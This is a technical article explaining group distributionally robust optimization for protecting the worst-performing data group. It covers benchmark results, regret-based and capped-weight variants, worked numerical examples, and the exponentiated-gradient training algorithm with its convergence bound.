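# Distributionally robust optimization for protecting the worst-performing group under heterogeneous training data

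## Why a good average can hide a failing group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, is a method of training machine-learning models on data that falls into distinct groups, such as patients from different hospitals or photographs from different settings. Ordinary training aims for good average performance over all the data, while group DRO aims to improve performance on whichever group the model does worst on. Ordinary training can produce a model that has high average accuracy but does poorly on one group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its average accuracy on new photographs was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, in a task where guessing scores 50%.

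Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that used only the background would classify nearly all the training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land.

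### What ordinary training minimises

A loss is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the smallest average loss over all n training examples:

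$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. Now sort the examples into groups. A group is a named part of the data with its own distribution. It may be a population, a data source, one phone in a network of phones, or a combination of a label and some other attribute, such as "waterbird on land". If group g makes up a share p_g of the examples, and L_g(θ) is the model's average loss on that group, then the quantity that ERM minimises is

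$$\sum_g p_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, regardless of group size.

If a small group makes up 100 of 10,000 examples, a model that is right on 97% of the other 9,900 and wrong on all 100 still has an average accuracy of 96.03%. That is less than one point below a model that is right on 97% of both groups. ERM can even favor such failures, because a change that gains half a point of accuracy on the large group and loses forty points on the small one still raises the average by about a tenth of a point.

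The same arithmetic applies to Waterbirds. The test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. If the 60.0% accuracy is for waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data, correcting every error in that group would raise the average only from 97.3% to about 97.8%.

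The size of the gap depends a good deal on the training recipe. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025) reported in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ERM with a heavy penalty on large weights reached 95.5% accuracy on average and 23.5% on the worst group of the same dataset. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 85.5% by choosing the settings and the stopping point on validation data with group labels. The 60.0% figure is therefore one point in a wide range, and tuning can fix part of the failure if the person doing it already knows which groups to check.

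More data in the same proportions may not help, and the failing group does not have to be small. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proved this with an example that has one possible input, two classes and two groups of equal size. In the first group the answer is always class 1, and in the second each class is equally likely. The predictor with the lowest average cross-entropy gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, and its loss on the second group is log(4/√3), or about 0.84. A predictor that gives each class a probability of 1/2 has a better worst case, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on both groups. More data would not remove ERM's disadvantage, because it comes from minimizing the average loss and not from a shortage of samples.

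### Four datasets that recur

Most tests of worst-group training use some or all of the four datasets below. The last column gives ERM's average and worst-group test accuracy. The CivilComments figures come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, and the other figures come from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM: average / worst |
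|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4: bird × background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land: 56 (1.2%) | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | Is this celebrity blond? | 4: hair colour × gender | 162,770 | Blond men: 1,387 (0.9%) | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 6: answer × negation word present or absent | 206,175 | Entailments with a negation word: 1,521 (0.7%) | 82.5% / 65.7% |
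| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | 16: toxic or not × eight identities mentioned | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention "other religions": 520 of 133,782 test comments (0.4%) | 92.2% / 56.0% |

Idrissi and colleagues swap the bird types in their Waterbirds counts, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land are listed as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe these images correctly.

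CivilComments exists in several versions, and the size of its smallest group depends on how the groups are defined. Koh and colleagues use 16 groups, based on the identities a comment mentions (not its author's identity) and its label. They split each identity by label because a single accuracy figure could hide that a classifier flags harmless comments about one identity and misses abuse of another. These groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. For training, Idrissi and colleagues use four broader groups (toxic or not, any identity or none), the smallest of which has 12,731 comments, nearly 5% of the data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a subset of 148,304 training comments, in which the smallest group has 1,003.

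### Why some groups fare worse

A group can do badly because it has few training examples. A network can memorise a few dozen examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test images, against 1.0 point for the largest group. But the smallest group does not always do worst. Koh and colleagues trained a model to recognise land use in satellite images taken before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. Oceania had the fewest training images of any region but the highest accuracy, at 59.1%. Africa, also short of images, had the lowest, at 32.3%. Koh and colleagues suspect that Oceania's infrastructure resembles that of regions with plenty of data, while Africa's is more distinct and may have changed more over the period. The same model scored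 69.1% on African images from the training years, so the weakness appeared only when region and time changed together.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but is unrelated to the label's meaning. On Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would score 95% on the training set and 0% on two of the four groups. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one, so a model can use a word like "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. CelebA also has an imbalanced label. Only 15% of its faces are blond (24% of the women, 2% of the men), so a classifier that always answered "not blond" would be right 85% of the time but wrong on every blond person.

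Idrissi and colleagues show how ERM learns such a rule in an artificial problem with a reliable feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The reliable feature alone would separate the classes almost perfectly, but they made the spurious feature four times as large, which makes it quicker to learn. ERM fitted the majority of each class with the spurious feature and memorised the remaining examples through the noise, so its training score was perfect but its accuracy on new minority examples was poor. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size removed the correlation between the spurious feature and the class, and the model then used the reliable feature.

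Some groups are also harder to predict or have noisier labels. This cause is the hardest to handle for any method that targets the worst group. Koh and colleagues raise the possibility that CivilComments annotators disagree more often about comments on some identities than on others. They could not measure how much of the gap this explains, because the groups are too small to train a model on each identity's comments alone and see how well it can do. No predictor can get the loss on the coin-toss group below log 2. The predictor with the lowest worst-group loss reaches that limit, but it raises the loss on the predictable group from 0.29 to 0.69. Whether that counts as protection or waste depends on why the worst group's loss is high, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

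### Changed proportions, new distributions and dependent examples

Suppose the training data is a mixture of groups, with share p_g for group g and distribution P_g within it. In a subpopulation shift, the data that the model meets in use is another mixture of the same groups:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g p_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{use}} = \sum_g q_g P_g$$

In a subpopulation shift, the group shares change from p to q while each P_g stays the same. A domain shift brings in distributions that were absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no patients. Group DRO addresses subpopulation shift. As Jeong and colleagues point out, it allows for any reweighting of the observed groups but no distribution outside their mixtures. The two kinds of shift can be hard to separate in practice. The satellite images combine known regions with unseen years, and Koh and colleagues note that a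 group may be present in training but so rare that the distinction hardly matters.

Yang and colleagues take subpopulation shift apart further. They treat an input x as a combination of core features, which determine the label, and attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the classifier's target into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

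Yang and colleagues assume that the factor for the core features stays fixed between training and use. The middle factor changes when an attribute is tied to a label only in training (a spurious correlation) or is merely rare (attribute imbalance). The factor P(y) changes when the labels are unbalanced. Yang and colleagues also count a fourth type of shift, in which an attribute never occurs in training. Under Koh and colleagues' definitions, this type belongs with domain shift, since reweighting the training groups cannot supply examples of an attribute that has none.

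Training proportions can be wrong for ordinary reasons. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, Mohri and colleagues observe that a phone's participation can depend on whether it is charging or online, so the pooled data reflects charging habits as well as phone use.

Writers on federated learning often call heterogeneous data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), but the term covers two separate problems. Data from several hospitals with different patients is not identically distributed, which is heterogeneity. Successive frames of one video are not independent, because each frame largely determines the next. Group DRO and related methods deal with heterogeneity. Mohri and colleagues assume that each client's examples are independent draws from that client's own distribution. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally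 Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) makes the same assumption and adds independence between clients. It allows the client distributions to differ, and the true mixture of clients to differ from their shares of the sample. If a client's thousand examples are near-copies of one another, they carry much less information than a thousand independent examples would, and changing the client's weight does not correct for this.

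### From Wald's rule to groups

Abraham Wald's minimax rule, from mid-century decision theory, picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Robust optimization, a field in its own right by the 1970s, applies that rule to problems with uncertain inputs. In distributionally robust optimization, the uncertain input is a probability distribution, and the modeller specifies an uncertainty set, the collection of distributions to guard against. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) included every distribution within a fixed divergence, a measure of statistical distance, from the observed one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found that this does little for classification. If every example can be reweighted separately, the worst case puts more weight on the misclassified ones. The classifier with the fewest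 errors on the training distribution therefore also has the best worst case, and the method aims for the same classifier as ERM. They proposed reweighting whole categories of examples instead, with the user specifying the categories. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the idea to topics in text, Mohri and colleagues applied it to clients in federated learning, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly.

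Group DRO defends against an unfavourable mix of known groups. Its hypothetical opponent can change only the groups' proportions and cannot alter an image, flip a label or insert a fake comment, so data tampering is a separate threat. Worst-case weighting may even make tampering more damaging. Hu and colleagues proved that the ball version of DRO amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, and they warn that this makes a model sensitive to outliers. Something similar could happen with groups. If an attacker planted mislabelled examples in one group, that group's loss would rise, and a method that moves weight towards high loss would give the planted examples more influence.

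## Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in its uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta)$$

Here L_Q(θ) is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from Q, and sup means the maximum, or the limit that the losses approach if no distribution attains it. If the model is used on data from a distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, its expected loss there cannot exceed the worst-case value, so this guarantee depends on which distributions the set contains. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) illustrates the motive with stock-keeping. A firm's records contain few periods of high demand, but running out of stock in one of them is very costly, so a planner may want to prepare for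 such periods to occur more often than they do in the records.

Group DRO fills $\mathcal{Q}$ with the mixtures of the known groups. With Δ for the set of all group weights q (non-negative numbers that sum to one), the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_g q_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g(θ) is the expected loss on group g, estimated in training by the average loss over that group's examples. ERM fixes q at the training shares p, while group DRO evaluates each candidate model at the q that maximises its expected loss.

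### Why the maximum falls on one group

For any one model the group losses are fixed numbers, and a weighted average of numbers is never larger than the largest of them. Suppose three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. An even mixture has a loss of 0.5, and only a mixture made up entirely of the third group reaches 0.9. The worst mixture is therefore the worst group on its own, and the objective simplifies to

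$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa and colleagues explain this geometrically. The allowed values of q form a simplex (a triangle for three groups), and because the weighted loss is linear in q, it reaches its maximum at a corner, where one group has all the weight. Mohri and colleagues use the same linearity to extend protection from a short list of chosen mixtures to every blend of them, so a model trained against the list is equally protected against the blends.

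This objective does not depend on group sizes or on the losses of groups below the maximum. Two models with the same worst-group loss score equally, even if one is much better on every other group. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, where they applied the objective to ensembles of decision trees. When a branch of a tree held no examples from the worst group, many different predictions were equally good by the objective. They chose among these predictions by starting the optimiser from the values of an ordinary forest.

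The corner result describes the worst case for a given model. The best model is often one for which two or more groups tie for the highest loss, and Mohri and colleagues describe it as the equilibrium of a game in which one player picks q and the other picks the model. When the losses are convex, ordinary weighted training with the right fixed q would also reach the minimax model. Nobody knows that q in advance, so the algorithms adjust q and the model together, but they do not always get close to the minimax solution. In a three-group simulation by Freni and colleagues, the squared distance from the exact minimax function was 2.25 for their modified forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO algorithm.

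### Why not guard against everything nearby

Much of the DRO literature defines $\mathcal{Q}$ without groups, as a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the pooled training data. A ball needs no group labels and covers shifts that nobody specified in advance. But it also contains distributions that would not arise in any realistic use, and these can determine the result because training minimises only the worst-case loss over the set. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups over balls for this reason.

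*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* describes training a model to do well on restaurant reviews even when most of the training text is news. The first method allowed the worst case to be any collection of sentences that made up at least 20% of the training data, so the probability of any sentence could be multiplied by up to five. This set of possible worst cases, which underlies conditional value at risk (CVaR), is closely related to a divergence ball. The worst fifth could consist entirely of garbled sentences, and training against it pushed perplexity on reviews (the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better) above 80. Ordinary training reached 43 on a corpus that was one-tenth reviews. When the worst case could vary only the proportions of ten topics, and the loss included a correction for each topic's difficulty, perplexity fell 5.5 points below ordinary training.

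Shrinking the ball does not always help. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a ball around an estimated distribution, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.03396 from the centre. A misleading distribution, which leaves out nearly a third of the range of outcomes, lies slightly closer, at 0.03329, so any ball that includes the true distribution also includes the misleading one. They propose a different distance that distinguishes the two and makes group DRO a special case. Group DRO takes a cruder approach, in which a person specifies in advance which proportions may change.

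### The coin-toss example, worked through

In Mohri and colleagues' example, group 1 always has class 1 and group 2, of equal size, is a fair coin. With only one possible input, a model is just a number r, the probability it gives to class 1. In natural logarithms the two losses are

$$L_1(r) = -\ln r, \qquad L_2(r) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r)$$

Pooled training minimises the average of the groups' losses, −¾ ln r − ¼ ln(1 − r). The minimum is at r = 3/4, the share of class 1 in the pooled data.

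Minimising the larger loss instead gives r = 1/2, where both losses equal ln 2. Since L₂ − L₁ = ½ ln(r/(1 − r)), group 1 has the larger loss when r is below 1/2, and that loss falls as r rises towards 1/2. Above 1/2, group 2 has the larger loss, and it grows with r.

A third option is to minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss any allowed model can reach on it. The lowest loss is 0 for group 1 and ln 2 for group 2. The two regrets are equal when r = 4(1 − r), which gives r = 0.8.

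| What training minimises | r | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss | Largest regret | Equivalent fixed weights (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 | 0.288 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Largest loss (group DRO) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0, 1 |
| Largest regret | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.570 | 0.223 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The last column follows because weighted training gives r = q₁ + q₂/2. On this problem, group DRO amounts to training only on group 2, the coin tosses. The worst loss falls by 0.144, while group 1's loss rises by 0.405. The model no longer overstates group 2's chance of class 1, but its accuracy on that group stays at 50% because nobody can predict a fair coin. Accuracy on group 1, which was perfect under the pooled model, now depends on how the software breaks ties.

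Minimising the largest regret moves the prediction in the opposite direction. Under ERM, group 1 has the larger regret (0.288, against 0.144 for group 2), so equalising the regrets raises r above 0.75 and gives the coin-toss group a higher loss than under ERM. Helping the "worst-off" group can therefore change the same model in opposite ways, depending on whether "worst-off" refers to loss or to regret.

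### When the highest loss is mostly noise

The coin is an extreme case of a general problem. For squared error, Freni and colleagues split a group's expected loss into two parts:

$$L_g(f) = \sigma_g^2 + \mathbb{E}_g\big[(f_g(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

Here f_g is the group's true average outcome for each input, and σ_g² is the variance of the noise around it. Training can reduce the model's error in estimating f_g but not σ_g². Group DRO ranks groups by the sum of the two, so the noisiest group can dominate the objective no matter how well the model already estimates f_g.

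Minimising the worst group's loss can help that group slightly while harming another much more, as an example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of both means, under squared loss. Choosing 0.3 gives a loss of 0.04 on the constant distribution and 0.29 on the noisy one, while choosing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst loss therefore selects 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy distribution by 0.03 but raises it on the constant one by 0.21.

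The same thing happens with real text. When Oren and colleagues removed the difficulty correction from the method in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews, and performance on reviews got worse. The damage was greatest in mixtures where news was already the larger source, so a method meant to help a neglected minority favoured the majority. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes a similar problem in estimating treatment effects across several sites, where a few noisy sites can dominate the minimax solution.

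When training data are noisy, minimising regret can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about the raw error in the worst group. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) reports a simulation that compressed data from five sources, each with its own noise level, into a few shared dimensions. Minimising the worst regret gave nearly the same result as on noiseless data. Minimising the worst reconstruction error gave a higher worst reconstruction error than the regret method did.

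### Subtracting what a group cannot avoid

Agarwal and Zhang propose replacing the loss in the DRO objective with regret. For groups, this gives

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big[ L_g(\theta) - \inf_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \Big]$$

When the loss is regret, the worst case over mixtures of groups is still a single group. A single model can do no better on a mixture than separate models, each fitted to one group, would do on average. The regret on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the group regrets, and so at most the largest of them. Freni and colleagues prove this for squared error. They also show that a bound on regret can extend to some new groups where a bound on raw error does not. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in every group, and a new group's true function is a blend of the training groups' functions. If the model class contains all such blends, the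 largest training regret also bounds the regret on the new group. The largest training error may not bound the new group's error, because the new group may be noisier than any in training.

Subtracting a fixed number from each group's loss doesn't change the ERM solution, because it only shifts the average loss by a constant. Group DRO weights the groups according to their losses, so there the subtraction can affect the result. It requires only a small change to the algorithm, but someone has to supply a number for each group.

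Oren and colleagues estimated a baseline loss for each topic with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. They then trained the main model on the excess loss, which is its loss minus the baseline's. DoReMi, a later method for choosing the training mixture of large language models, also uses excess loss. The baseline can be crude as long as its error is about the same on every topic, because a constant error doesn't change how the topics rank. This is hard to check when the topics differ in kind.

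The coin-toss example shows what an uneven error does. Subtract b from group 2's loss and nothing from group 1's, and the solution becomes

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2b}}$$

Setting b = 0 gives group DRO, and setting b = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 gives minimax regret. At b ≈ 0.549, the solution is the same as ERM's. If someone overestimates the coin's unavoidable loss and sets b to 0.9, the prediction rises to 0.86 and group 2's loss to 1.05. Setting a group's baseline too high understates its excess loss, so training gives that group too little weight.

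Agarwal and Zhang define the reference as the lowest training loss that any model in the class reaches on the reweighted sample. This requires one extra training run per group. It also fails for an overparameterised model, which can drive the training loss on any group to almost zero. Every reference is then close to zero, and the regret on the training data is close to the raw loss. The reference therefore has to be computed on data that the reference model was not trained on.

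Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, train on excess loss for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. A group's excess loss is its loss minus a reference, which estimates the lowest loss achievable for that group. To calculate the reference, they split the group's patients into parts, hold one part out, choose and train a model on the rest, and record its loss on the held-out part. They repeat this for every part, average the losses, and subtract a margin for sampling error, because a reference that is too high would understate the group's excess loss. They tested the method on artificial data with known best losses, where the largest group had almost uninformative tests and the rarest, with 100 patients, had very good ones. Group DRO on raw loss left the rarest group with a regret of 0.51, compared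 with 0.53 under ERM, while the largest group's regret was 0.02. Training on excess loss lowered the worst regret to 0.39. When the rarest group had only 30 patients and the largest had 20,000, training on raw loss and on excess loss gave similar results (0.67 and 0.65), because the rarest group also had the highest raw loss.

The gains were much smaller on real patients. In a US health survey, the groups' references were within 0.04 of each other, and the choice of objective made little difference. Data from four cardiology hospitals showed that the method depends on reliable references. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, the safety margin cut the reference from 0.238 to 0.076, which made its excess loss look much larger than the first estimate suggested. Konti and colleagues report a worst excess loss of 0.276 for excess-loss training and 0.197 for group DRO, and they attribute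 the worse result for excess-loss training to the unreliable references. But they computed both figures with those same references. Excess-loss training had the lower raw worst-group loss, at 0.558 compared with 0.589 for group DRO. The paper reports no significance test for either difference, so the hospital data does not settle which objective is better.

Freni and colleagues also consider a correction that needs no reference model. It subtracts the error of always predicting zero from the model's error, which cancels the noise that both contain. However, this correction strongly favours cautious predictions. For linear models, it picks the coefficients closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' own coefficients. If a treatment helps one group and harms another, the chosen coefficients may be exactly zero, so the model predicts no effect for anyone.

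Even with perfect references, regret can lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with two groups and three models:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly above 0.5 |

Minimax regret selects B, but most people would prefer C, which is almost as good for group 1 and far better for group 2. Group DRO selects C. Minimax regret goes wrong here because it measures group 1's loss against model A's loss of zero, a standard that no reasonable shared model can approach.

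Regret also does not count loss caused by limited information. Konti and colleagues prove that, within one population, recording more tests never raises the best achievable loss. A clinic with poor equipment may therefore have a high loss and almost no regret. Reweighting will not help its patients much, but they still receive worse predictions, which a report listing only regret would hide. Regret seems to me better for setting weights, and raw loss for deciding where to collect better data.

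### Limits on the weights

Another remedy leaves the loss alone and restricts q. Mohri and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as q moves away from the training shares p:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \; - \; \mu \sum_g \frac{(q_g - p_g)^2}{p_g}$$

The second sum is the chi-squared divergence between q and p. (The full objective also penalises the model's complexity.) With μ = 0 this is group DRO, and as μ grows the solution approaches ERM. A hard cap on the divergence has a similar effect. In the coin-toss example, a cap of 0.25 keeps group 2's weight at or below 0.75. The prediction becomes 0.625, with a loss of 0.470 for group 1 and 0.725 for group 2. Compared with ERM, group 2 keeps more than three-quarters of the reduction in loss it would get from full group DRO, while group 1's loss rises by less than half as much as it would under full group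 DRO.

The penalty needs only the group shares and a value for μ. It also discourages putting a large weight on a loss estimated from few examples, which is statistically unreliable. But because p_g is in the denominator, it penalises extra weight on small groups most. Putting all the weight on group g gives a divergence of 1/p_g − 1, which is 1 for a group with half of the data and about 85 for the waterbirds on land, the group that most needs the extra weight in that dataset.

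Oren and colleagues instead cap each topic's weight at 1/α times its share of the training data. Suppose α is 0.2 and three topics have shares of 20%, 70% and 10% and losses of 40, 30 and 60. The third topic has the highest loss and receives its maximum weight of 0.5, the first receives the remaining 0.5, and the second receives nothing. The right α is the smallest share of the training data that the test population could represent, but this share is seldom known. In their experiments, a wrong α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. They never set α below 0.2 because training became unstable. With α at 0.2, the waterbirds on land could receive at most 6% of the weight.

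Neither limit depends on why a group's loss is high. A small group with noisy labels gets the same ceiling as a small group that the model has underfit, which is why Oren and colleagues used a ceiling and a baseline together.

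## How training shifts weight towards the worst group

The simplest way to lower the worst group's loss is to measure every group's loss, take a training step on the group with the highest loss, and repeat. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces group DRO with this rough procedure before giving the full algorithm. The procedure works badly when two groups nearly tie for the highest loss, which often happens near the best model. A step that helps one group makes the other the worst, and the next step may undo the first group's improvement. Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm also switched to the worst group at each update, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

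The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues changes the group weights q gradually. It treats training as a two-player game over the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g(θ), in which one player adjusts the model parameters θ to lower the loss and the other adjusts q to raise it. If the group losses are convex and neither player can do better by moving alone, θ solves the group DRO objective.

### One step of the algorithm

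Training starts with some group weights, usually equal ones, and two step sizes, η_q for the weights and η_θ for the model. Each step of the published algorithm has four parts:

1. Draw a group g, with the same chance for each of the m groups, and then draw an example (x, y) from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of the step size times the loss on that example, and leave the other weights alone.
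3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Move the model parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight.

In symbols, parts 2 and 4 are

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta; x, y)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but a quarter of the draws, because the algorithm samples the four groups, rather than individual images, with equal probability. The group's weight q_g then scales how much each draw affects the model.

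The weight update is called exponentiated gradient ascent. The gradient of the score with respect to q_g is the group's loss, and the exponential keeps every weight positive. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies the version that updates all groups at once as Hedge, a 1997 online learning algorithm, applied to a maximisation problem. Training on excess loss means subtracting each group's reference from its loss in the exponent. The model's gradient formula stays the same because the reference does not depend on θ.

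Neural networks usually train on batches of examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition across languages, sets out the batch version of the algorithm. For each batch, the algorithm averages the losses within each group, updates every group's weight from its average, and takes one gradient step on the weighted sum. Batches drawn at random can miss a small group. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 for their image networks. If batches of that size were drawn at random from Waterbirds, about 22% would contain no waterbird on land and so give no information about that group. Drawing groups with equal probability makes this very unlikely.

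Shifting weight towards the worst group adds little work. Sagawa and colleagues found that the running time differed by less than 5% from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent over the same number of passes through the data, because both methods spend most of their time computing losses and gradients.

### A numerical example

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and start with equal weights of 0.5. Each step updates both weights, with a step size of 0.5. The first step multiplies group 1's weight by e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 and group 2's by e^0.5 ≈ 1.649, giving 0.553 and 0.824. Dividing each by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60.

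| Steps taken | Weight of group 1 (loss 0.2) | Weight of group 2 (loss 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

These numbers assume that the losses never change. The ratio of the two weights then grows by a factor of e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 at every step. In general, each group's weight depends on the sum of all its past losses:

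$$q_g^{(t)} \; \propto \; q_g^{(0)} \exp\Big( \eta_q \sum_{s=1}^{t} L_g^{(s)} \Big)$$

In real training, the losses respond to the weights. As group 2's weight rises, the gradient steps fit group 2 more closely and its loss falls, often while group 1's loss rises. Once group 1 has the higher loss, its weight starts to rise again. But the weights depend on past losses as well as current ones, so they adjust with a delay. If the two losses swapped places after ten steps, the weights would take another ten steps to become equal again.

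A model with a single parameter θ shows the effect of this delay. Let group 1's loss be θ² and group 2's be (1 − θ)² + 0.4, where nothing can remove the 0.4. Training with equal weights gives θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.65. The minimax solution is θ = 0.7, where both losses are 0.49, and it requires a weight of 0.7 on group 2. Starting from θ = 0.5 and equal weights, with a model step size of 0.1, twenty steps of exact updates go as follows:

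| Weight step size | Range of group 2's weight | Worst-group loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.41 to 0.98 | 0.51 |

With the smallest step size, the model remains close to equal weighting, so the worst group gets little protection within the training time. With a step size of 5, the weights swing back and forth. After six steps the model has overshot so far that group 1's loss is 0.66, higher than the worst loss at the start. The swings die down in this example because the updates are exact. When each update uses a few random examples, a large step size also makes the weights respond to random variation, since one unusually hard example can increase its group's weight several-fold.

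### The convergence result

Averaging removes much of the swinging. In the run with a step size of 5, the average of the twenty values of θ is 0.705, and a model with that value has a worst-group loss of 0.497, close to the best possible 0.49. The convergence result that Sagawa and colleagues prove is about such an average. Let θ̄ be the average of the parameters over T steps, and let ε_T be the worst-group loss of θ̄ minus the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model can reach. Then the expected value of ε_T over the random draws satisfies

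$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \; \le \; \frac{2m V}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad V^2 = 10 \, B_\ell^2 \log m + 10 \, (B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2$$

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The loss is convex in θ, so that the loss at an average of two parameter settings is never above the average of their losses.
- The loss lies between 0 and B_ℓ, and its gradient is never longer than B_∇.
- The allowed parameters form a convex set and are no longer than B_Θ.
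- Each step uses a fresh draw from the chosen group's distribution.

Logistic regression with bounded inputs and parameters satisfies the first three. When training reuses a fixed dataset, the result applies only to loss on that dataset, and loss on new data needs a separate statistical analysis.

The error bound shrinks with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three constants equal to one, guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps. With 40 groups, it takes about 30 million. These are upper bounds, and a run may converge much sooner.

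### Why many groups slow the algorithm down

The bound contains the number of groups, m, as a factor because each step samples only one group. To estimate all m losses without bias from a single draw, the analysis multiplies the observed loss by m and enters zero for the other groups. With 40 groups that each have a loss of 0.5, every estimate consists of one entry of 20 and 39 zeros. These estimates vary widely, and the error bound grows with their largest entry. Apart from a logarithmic term, the bound is proportional to m/√T, so the number of draws needed to guarantee a given error grows with m².

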